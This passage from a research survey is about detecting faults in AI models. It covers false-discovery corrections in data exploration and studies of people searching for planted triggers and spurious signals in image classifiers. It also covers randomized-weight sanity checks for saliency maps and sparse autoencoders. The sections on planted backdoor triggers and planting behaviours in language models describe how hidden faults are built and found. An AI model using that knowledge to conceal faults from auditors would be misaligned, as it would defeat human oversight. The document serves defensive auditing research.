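Zgraggen warns that the rate of false findings, over 60% in this experiment, may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets. The data also gave false relationships many more chances to appear than real ones, because only about one pair of columns in ten was related. An auditor who opens features at random may face even worse odds, since perhaps only a handful out of thousands relate to a fault.

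Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that the participants lost nothing by reporting a false pattern, so they may have tried to report as many patterns as possible. The tool also didn't show how uncertain the averages in its charts were. Sarma and colleagues contrast the result with an experiment by Battle and Heer, in which people used Tableau, a commercial charting program, to answer specific questions and were wrong at most 25% of the time.

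In their own experiment, participants played a manager who had to decide which sales regions made a profit on average. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw results for only 20. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at once, and their pay depended on their decisions. Those who saw a dot for each store did worse than a significance test applied to every region without correction for multiple comparisons. Those who saw a 50% confidence interval or a probability curve did better than the uncorrected test but worse than a corrected one. Participants answered the same question about every chart, so the task was much narrower than exploration. Still, a feature page that lists activating examples resembles the dots more than the intervals, and it would be easy to add an interval to a claim such as "80% of this feature's passages are about passwords".

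### Counting the looks during a session

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons, a finding needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons overlap, but it misses many real patterns.

A more lenient aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

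$$p_k \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts three findings, whereas Bonferroni's accepts one. But if the analyst then makes five more comparisons that show nothing, the limits halve and only the first finding survives. She may already have acted on the other two.

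Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, wanted verdicts that don't change later. Their tool, AWARE, gives the user a budget, $W$, which starts at $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 0.0475. Before each test the tool sets a threshold $\alpha_j$, and afterwards it updates the budget:

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1}+\alpha & \text{if } p_j \le \alpha_j \quad\text{(a finding)}\\[4pt] W_{j-1}-\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if } p_j > \alpha_j \quad\text{(no finding)}\end{cases}$$

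One of their rules subtracts a tenth of the initial budget for each test that finds nothing, which gives a significance threshold of about 0.0047. Ten such tests in a row use up the budget, and one finding adds enough for ten more. Another rule subtracts three-quarters of whatever is left each time. Its threshold starts at a generous 0.034 but falls to 0.00003 after five tests without a finding. Any rule of this kind limits a variant of the false discovery rate, the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings plus a small constant.

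AWARE also needs rules for what counts as a test. By default, a chart of the whole dataset doesn't count. A filtered chart, such as one showing the gender of people who earn over $50,000, counts as a test of whether the filter makes a difference. If the user puts a chart with the opposite filter beside it, a test comparing the two charts replaces the first test. The user can correct or delete any of these guesses, and a gauge at the side of the screen shows the remaining budget.

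In simulations, the rules kept the average false discovery rate at about 5% or lower. The researchers also replayed 115 comparisons that real users had made with census data, and the rate reached 9% for some rules. They call this experiment a straw man because nobody knows which patterns in the census are real, so they had to use a strict test on the full data as the answer key. Neither experiment measured whether people who see the gauge reach better conclusions. The analysis assumes that the tests are independent, so adapting the method to overlapping features would require a further correction.

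A budget like this would frustrate an auditor during her search. She expects nearly every feature she opens to be harmless, so under the first rule she would have to stop after ten. Zgraggen points out that in security work a missed pattern can be disastrous, so there is reason to tolerate many false alarms early on. The budget seems better suited to the claims in her report. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the tests are independent and a user doesn't choose findings by their p-values, she can report only those she considers important without raising the expected share of false ones. An auditor could therefore report only the findings that concern security.

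Correcting for unreported comparisons requires a record of them, and the 2018 experiment needed eye tracking and a long interview to get one. A simple program sorted participants' comparisons into five kinds, based on what they had said aloud when reporting a finding, and was right 68% of the time. The log that an audit needs anyway would list the pages a user opened, but not what she was looking for on them.

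### Drawing the expected pattern first

An easier remedy is to ask people what they expect before they see the data. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* with 80 crowdworkers, who each answered 16 questions, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time. Half first tilted a line on an empty chart to show the relationship they expected and moved a slider to show how unsure they were. They then saw a sample of data beside their drawing. The other half saw only the sample. Everyone then described in words and drew what they thought the true relationship was.

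Most samples had only nine points, and six of the 16 were misleading. For instance, the points might slope upwards although the two quantities were unrelated.

| | Drew their expectation first | Saw the data first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| False share of the reported relationships | 47.2% | 53.5% |

The benefit was modest, and almost half of the relationships that the better group reported didn't exist. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on the sample's size or on whether the sample was misleading. In a second experiment, they also highlighted evidence against the participant's expectation and showed how uncertain the sample was, but neither addition helped significantly.

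An auditor should be cautious about this result because the researchers set the true relationships to match what 40 other crowdworkers said they believed. Participants' expectations were therefore a good guide to the answer, and anything that made participants rely on them was likely to help. An auditor of a model with a concealed fault is in nearly the opposite position, because the concealment relies on her expecting the model to behave normally. Writing down her expectations would still give her a record of what surprised her. This goes one step further than the remedy for anchoring in DECODE, because the user commits herself before seeing the examples as well as before seeing the machine's explanation.

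### Holding data back

The oldest remedy is to explore one part of the data and test the resulting claims on the rest. Zhao and colleagues show that splitting the data this way makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose two populations have averages of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 4, and the analyst has 500 records from each. A test on all the data detects the difference 99% of the time. If she splits the records in half, a test on either half detects it 87% of the time, and requiring both tests to succeed lowers this to $0.87^2$, or 76%.

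Splitting the data doesn't remove the multiple comparisons problem either. Noise passes both tests only $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of the time, but over 25 comparisons the chance of at least one false alarm is back up to 6%. An analyst who keeps returning to the same reserved data will eventually find a false pattern there too.

An auditor of a language model should find it much easier to get new data. Jean can't get another ten years of donors, but an auditor can quickly run another million tokens through the model and see whether a feature still responds to passwords. The auditor would need to fix the claim beforehand, including the threshold for calling the feature active, and test it on text that she didn't use to choose the feature. But new text can't test every claim. If she notices that two features have unusually similar directions, this is a fact about one set of weights, and she would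 have to train another sparse autoencoder to see whether it recurs.

### Exploration as rough model checking

Holding data back treats exploration and confirmation as separate stages. Hullman and Gelman doubt that they are, because they think both involve checking data against a model. In one of their examples, an estate agent looks at house prices in Ames, Iowa. The agent might first look at a chart of prices by neighborhood and compare them with a bell curve, a model that is only in the agent's head. Next the agent might fit a formula that predicts price from floor area and number of bedrooms, and plot the errors to see what the formula fails to explain.

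Hullman and Gelman describe such comparisons as model checks in the Bayesian sense. The analyst imagines, or the software simulates, the data a model would produce, and the analyst then looks for how the real data differ. Hullman and Gelman complain that popular charting programs offer little help with this and often show averages by default, which hides variation. Their argument is mainly theoretical, although the experiment with confidence intervals supports the part about uncertainty.

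Their view has a practical advantage over AWARE's for someone studying a model's internals. AWARE tests whether a filter makes any difference at all, and in a language model it nearly always will. Almost any feature is slightly more active on some kinds of text than on others, and with millions of tokens a test will detect tiny differences. An auditor would get a long list of findings that are true but unimportant. Showing a few random features next to the suspect one would avoid this.

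Koonchanok and colleagues describe a strict form of this comparison, called a lineup, which Buja and colleagues proposed. The software hides the real chart among decoys it generated without the pattern, and a person who hasn't seen the data tries to pick it out. With 19 decoys, a guess succeeds 5% of the time. The method fails if the decoys are too simple, because the real chart stands out for reasons other than the pattern.

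For an audit, the decoys could be the activating examples of 19 other features that are active about as often as the suspect one. They would also need to account for how the auditor chose the suspect. If she picked it as the strangest of 400 features, it would probably stand out among 19 random ones even in a harmless model. A fairer decoy would be the strangest of 400 features from a similar model that nobody suspects.

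## Experiments in which people search for a planted fault

Planting a fault in a model, like generating a table of data with known patterns, means researchers know in advance what there is to find. They can then give people the model and a tool and count how many find the fault, which design studies couldn't do.

The number of people who reject a faulty model means little without a comparison. If 40 out of 50 people reject a faulty model after looking at a display, but 35 out of 50 also reject a sound one, the display has mostly made them distrust models in general. A good experiment therefore includes a sound model and a group of people who work without the tool. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two common forms of the test. In one, people examine a faulty model, say what is wrong with it, and decide whether they would trust it. In the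 other, they see explanations of two models that perform about equally well and choose between them, without knowing that only one has a fault.

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories.

### Faults that show up on a heat map

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains an image classifier's answer by showing the parts of the picture that contributed most to it. The researchers deliberately built a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, including a husky in snow that it had labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labeled a husky. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cause of its answers, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 25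 mentioned snow and three trusted the classifier.

No group of students answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the ten pictures, which included two very revealing mistakes.

Many later experiments used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect the model's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the answer's score for each pixel. Gradients are often noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over $N$ copies of the picture $x$, each with different random noise $n_i$ added:

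$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x f(x+n_i).$$

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background. Most participants said the maps of this faulty model didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model with mislabeled training data more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

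The 2021 study *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested a more demanding skill, predicting a model's answers to new pictures. Participants looked at 15 pictures with the model's answers, in three rounds, and made predictions after each round. With a husky and wolf classifier like the one from 2016, people who had seen the best kind of saliency map were right 84% of the time in the last round, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. A control group saw maps unrelated to the model and did slightly worse than people with no maps, so the benefit didn't come from just having a map to look at.

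None of the six kinds of map helped people predict when another model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky experiment, the snow was in a different part of the picture from the animal, so a heat map could highlight it. If a model relies on the wrong aspect of the fox itself, such as its color, a map can only highlight the fox. The husky experiment was also easier because the model had misclassified half of the pictures participants saw, whereas an auditor looking for a rare fault may have no mistakes to examine.

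### Known faults, unknown faults and false alarms

In these experiments, people looked at pictures that contained the cause of the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished this situation from the one an auditor faces in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds.

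Training a model on a signal doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, so the researchers measured this with a spurious score. For a signal $c$ that points to answer $j$, the score is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(\text{model answers } j \text{ with } c \text{ added} \;\big|\; \text{model does not answer } j \text{ without } c\big).$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of these answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for any of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every answer. The gap between the cut-offs clearly separates faulty models from normal ones, but a model counts as neither if a signal changes 40% of its answers, which would be a serious fault in practice.

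They then compared saliency maps using an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and below 0.005 for two unrelated photographs. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results of four kinds of saliency map for the hospital tag and the bone-age models.

| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
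|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault: faulty model's map of an X-ray with the tag, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: normal model's map of an X-ray with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown fault: faulty and normal models' maps of an X-ray without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second row shows that maps of a normal model also highlight the tag, although the model ignores it, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence of a fault. It is hardly evidence at all for the dog classifiers, where gradient maps of the normal model scored 0.76 against the ideal map and those of the faulty model scored 0.71.

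The bottom row shows the case where an auditor has no pictures with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues call this the cause-for-concern measure, and a high value means that the faulty model's maps look normal. The value for Guided Backprop is high. The other three are low by the researchers' own rule of thumb, which seems to fit poorly with their conclusion that the maps give no warning. But an auditor usually has no normal model to compare with, and even if she had one, she couldn't tell what is wrong just from seeing that the maps differ. It would help to know how similar the maps of two normal models are to each other, because if they also score about 0.37, the difference in the table has nothing to do with the fault.

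None of the four kinds of map revealed blur, even on pictures that contained it. For the bone-age models, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21.

Two other kinds of explanation require the user to choose what to test. Concept activation starts with a set of pictures that share a concept, such as X-rays with a tag. A simple classifier learns to separate their activations $h$ from those of other pictures, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of the score $f_k$ for answer $k$ is then

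$$s = \nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v.$$

A positive value means that moving the activations towards the concept raises the score. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with few false alarms, but it didn't detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between the faulty and normal models. An auditor who didn't think to test for tags would not have found them with this method.

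Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer. If the user picks an X-ray with a tag, a faulty model's list will contain many other X-rays with tags. The user has to pick a suitable X-ray and notice what the listed ones have in common.

### What people concluded when nobody told them about the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about the possible irrelevant signals. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The table shows the median ratings.

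| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people who hadn't been told about the signals to reject the faulty model. Among those who had been told, only those who used concept activation rejected it.

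Explanations may still have helped the people who weren't told. With any of the three explanations, they rated the faulty model one point lower than people who saw only predictions did, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. Training-point ranking seems to have caused general distrust, because the normal model also got a 3. But SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the rating only for the faulty model, so perhaps some people sensed a problem without being able to say what it was. Even so, a middling rating is not much use in an audit report.

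A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a fault. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) mention in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A participant who noticed the blurred backgrounds but didn't mind them would look the same in the ratings as one who noticed nothing.

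### Explanations compared with a page of sorted pictures

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, one with its legs moved inwards and the other with them moved outwards. They also made the animals' color and the shape of the blocks related to which animal was shown, and confirmed by experiment that the model used both. Background and posture had no consistent effect on the model. They asked participants directly whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model, and paid a bonus for every correct answer.

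One group saw only pictures and the model's outputs, as a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how strongly the model favored one animal. Another group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered to change the model's answer. The researchers could produce these exactly because their network is invertible, which means that it can turn its internal list of numbers back into a picture. If $\varphi$ is the network and $w$ the direction that raises the score, the altered picture is

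$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The last group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the model's activations, each illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions. The researchers recruited 240 people and analyzed the answers of 192.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with sorted pictures | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
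|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Color | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell whether its color, shape or leg position mattered. Heat maps of foxes have the same problem.

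Counterfactuals were no better overall than the sorted pictures, since the difference between 81% and 85% isn't significant. They helped many more people notice the color bias, which was the harder one to find, but they also led 21% of people to call the background relevant, compared with 4% of those with the sorted pictures. The background does change slightly in the altered pictures, by about a tenth as much as the animals' color, and some participants took this as evidence. An auditor with time to check her findings might accept this trade-off.

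Many people who missed the color bias reasoned that color couldn't matter because both animals came in both colors. They expected a relevant attribute to decide every case. Others noticed that one animal was more likely to be blue. A display could encourage people to look for such tendencies by showing how often the model gives each answer for each color.

### Twelve planted triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the search for planted faults into a benchmark. Its classifier sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and has 12 planted triggers, each of which causes a particular wrong answer. Four are small pasted images, such as a smiley face; four are visual styles, such as a wood-grain texture over the whole picture; and four are ordinary objects, such as a fork. The pasted images and styles work between 82% and 100%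 of the time, and the objects between 31% and 43%.

The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a pasted trigger. They measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the model's answer changes, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others beat it on average, but not by much.

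Six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average. Only one of the six uses gradients, although ten of the 16 methods do. The other five, including occlusion, work by changing the picture and observing the output, so they would work with black-box access. More access to the model didn't produce better maps here. Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model's upper layers, and stay nearly the same after researchers replace the weights of those layers with random numbers.

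Saliency maps need a picture that contains the trigger, which an auditor may not have. Feature synthesis instead makes new pictures that cause a chosen answer. For a small patch $\delta$, one such method looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\log p_c(x \text{ with } \delta \text{ at position } t)\big] - \lambda R(\delta),$$

where $p_c$ is the model's probability for the chosen answer $c$ and $R$ penalizes patches that look like noise. Averaging over many pictures and positions favors patches that work almost anywhere. If the model has learned to answer "cicada" whenever it sees a fork, the search may produce something like a fork.

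Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two of their own. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten pictures per trigger from a single method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine methods. People then chose each trigger from a list of eight options. The group with all the pictures did best, choosing correctly 49% of the time on average, though its lead over the best single method wasn't significant. No method reliably revealed the styles.

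Chance is 12.5% with eight options, so 49% is well above guessing. But it overstates how often people recognized a trigger. If a share $q$ of the answers came from recognition and the rest were blind guesses, then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{8} = 0.49,$$

which gives $q = 0.42$. The list may have helped with some of these too. A brown smear with prongs is easier to identify as a fork when "fork" is one of eight choices.

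The researchers also gave every synthesis method the wrong category that the trigger produces. An auditor who didn't know it would have to run the search for all 1,000 categories and look at 10,000 pictures, which would take about 14 hours at five seconds each. Four of the triggers each work only on pictures from one category, such as wallets, and the researchers supplied that category too. An auditor who knew neither category would have to search 999,000 pairs and look at about ten million pictures. Every question had a correct trigger among its options, so the benchmark can't measure how often people would report a trigger in a model that has none.

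Two of the methods picked ten neurons in a late layer of the network that strongly affected the wrong answer, and made pictures that activated them. People did worse with these pictures than with pictures made for the wrong answer itself. The researchers suspect that a trigger works through several neurons together, and that many of the pictures showed things unrelated to it.

### The 2024 competition

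The researchers then invited others to beat the 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team set a new record by improving one of the benchmark's synthesis methods. Styles remained hard to find with every method.

A side challenge came closer to an audit. The classifier had four more triggers, which the organizers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find them, but had one guess for each and no list of options. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the results for five entries. Two identified all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified one, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Specialists working for as long as they liked evidently did much better than members of the public with ten pictures, although the specialists knew that each trigger was an object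 and which wrong answer it caused.

Both perfect entries compared the faulty classifier with a sound one. One, TextCAVs, is a form of concept activation that takes the name of a concept instead of a set of pictures. A language model suggests a long list of names, and the program ranks them by how much more sensitive the faulty classifier is to each than the sound one is. This removes much of the difficulty that Adebayo and colleagues found with concept activation, because the user no longer has to think of the right concept, although it still has to be on the list. In an audit, an earlier version of the model could replace the sound classifier, but the comparison would miss any fault that both versions share.

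Newer work on image models also tries to reduce the guessing. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by the location of the irrelevant signals a model relies on, and some small groups contain a large share of the model's errors. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) presents a test that checks a model's weights directly for planted triggers. An auditor could use such results to decide which images or models to examine first.

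### From image classifiers to language models

The success rates in these experiments were measured on small classifiers, with tools that few people would now use on a large language model, so they do not show how often an auditor using a feature browser would find a fault. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes its own task as only a basic sanity check. Planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect on a model, so an accidental fault may be harder to find.

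Language models are harder to search than image classifiers. Synthesizing a trigger is more difficult in text because a program can adjust pixels gradually but can only replace one token with another. A language model can also misbehave in ways that nobody has listed, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of possible wrong answers. Finally, people take longer to read ten passages than to look at ten pictures.

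Sparse autoencoders have an advantage over the 2022 concept activation method because they can show an auditor a feature she would never have thought to test. She still has to recognize the feature as a sign of a fault, and the people who weren't told about the signals had trouble doing this.

Researchers have since planted behaviours in language models too, and often have AI agents search for them. An experiment in which people search with a feature browser could borrow much from the image studies. It could include some models with no planted fault, tell participants nothing about the fault, ask for a written description instead of a choice from a list, and give one group only a chat window. If 50% of people found the fault by chatting and 80% found it with the browser, an experiment with about 40 people in each group would detect the difference four times out of five.

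## Tests of whether the displayed evidence is faithful to the model

People can read a display correctly and still be misled if it has little to do with the model. Researchers can check for this without human participants by changing the model, the text or a single feature and seeing whether the display or the output changes as it should.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) sets three conditions for a useful set of features. We should be able to describe when each feature is active, and the description should hold on varied text. Changing a feature should affect later layers in a way that fits its description. Together, the features should account for a good part of what the layer does. Experiments on models with random weights show that a feature page can look convincing even if the model has learned nothing.

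### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. If a display looks much the same after random numbers replace them, it can't be showing what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Draw the saliency map of a picture with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in more and more layers from the top down, until none of the trained weights are left.
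3. Draw the map again for the same picture, with the same settings.
4. Compare the two maps by eye and with a measure of similarity, such as rank correlation.

A second version of the test uses a new model trained on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. This model could only memorize the labels, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures, though it was right on over 95% of the training pictures. A map that is the same for this model as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how pictures relate to those labels.

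Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed whichever layers the researchers randomized, and they resemble the output of an edge detector. In the 2022 experiment with hospital tags, Guided Backprop's maps came closest to the ideal map of the tag, but perhaps only because a tag has sharp edges.

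The result for some other methods depends on how the display draws the map. One such method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose a model adds up four pixels with weights 3, −1, 2 and −2, and the pixels are 0, 0, 5 and 5. The map is then 0, 0, 10, −10. With random weights of 1, −3, −2 and 2, it is 0, 0, −10, 10. The two maps look identical if the display shows only the strength of each value, but using separate colors for positive and negative values reveals that the signs have flipped. Adebayo and colleagues saw this on real networks, where the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the signed maps had dropped to zero almost at once.

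Defenders of the failed methods have questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that its outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, the saliency maps for a trained model and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures containing a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how one picks the random numbers, although every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomization.

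These replies seem fair, so an auditor should run the test on pictures like the ones she is studying. But passing the test is not enough to show that a method is faithful. Plain gradient maps pass, yet in the 2022 experiment they highlighted hospital tags that the normal model did not use.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then used a language model to explain 100 features from each autoencoder and to take the fuzz test on its explanations. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped.

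Explanations of a random model's features may score well because a word such as "harbor" still enters the model as the same list of numbers every time, and the random weights always transform that list in the same way. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "harbor", and the explanation "the word 'harbor'" will be correct. In a control condition that supports this account, the researchers gave each word a new list of random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

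To show what the scores miss, the researchers measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that is active only on "harbor" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, presumably because later features stand for more abstract things. In the random models, average entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise. A feature page could easily show the feature's entropy next to its explanation score.

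Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders do learn something from trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Explanation scores separated the trained and random versions of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and the random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored fairly low. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* wrote that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' result but thought the automatic labeling partly explained it. This account is second-hand, but it fits the "harbor" example, since features for single words are the easiest to label.

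Other checks do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for a random GPT-2, but the random model's features did not recur across sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features among a model's raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder. Its automatic search was tested on untrained copies of three models. For two of them, it found nothing among 200 candidates. For the third, it found one "feature", a meaningless mixture that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The researchers tried only one set of random weights per model, but the result shows that a method can pass this kind of test.

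*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The average explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training.

This result is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough for a direction unrelated to a real concept to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Versions with fully random parts are a fairer comparison, and they did worse on most tests. When the researchers fixed the weights that detect each feature at random values, only about 30% of the features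 got an explanation score above 0.7, though the page for any of those features could still look coherent to an auditor.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. An auditor with a striking finding would run her whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies of the model. If the finding is stronger than anything in the copies, its p-value is

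$$p = \frac{1}{B+1},$$

so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Some kinds of randomization cost almost nothing, but training a new sparse autoencoder on each copy is expensive. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each of theirs, so 20 would take ten days.

The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That reason does not apply to audit findings. However, beating random copies shows only that the model learned something in training, and an auditor wants to know whether it learned something harmful.

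### The same neuron on different text

The choice of activating examples can also mislead, and testing with random weights won't detect this. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated it most differed by source. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have confidently misjudged what activates the neuron.

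To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

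The patterns the annotators found were real, because they seldom agreed on one in randomly drawn sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's examples is no evidence that the model uses that neuron for anything in particular. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by where BERT places sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to be near one another and to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the top sentences for a direction can share one theme in one collection and a different theme in another, even if the direction represents neither. Some directions did have a more general meaning. For about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily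 more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within one collection. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences for only 7.4% of pairs.

Sparse autoencoder features may suffer less from this problem than neurons do, because the autoencoder's training selects their directions, but the study predates these features, so it did not test them. An auditor can guard against the problem by viewing activating examples from several datasets side by side, including text similar to what the model handles in use.

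*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests its explanations of individual weights in models trained to have few nonzero weights. An explanation counts only if it holds up on average over ten pieces of text that the researchers hadn't used to write it. Among the weights with the largest effect on the model's predictions, roughly a quarter passed. Although these models are supposed to be easier to understand than ordinary ones, an auditor who read only the weights whose explanations passed would miss most of the important ones.

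### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of an activation $x$ and those of its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Researchers usually report it as the share of variance explained,

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$
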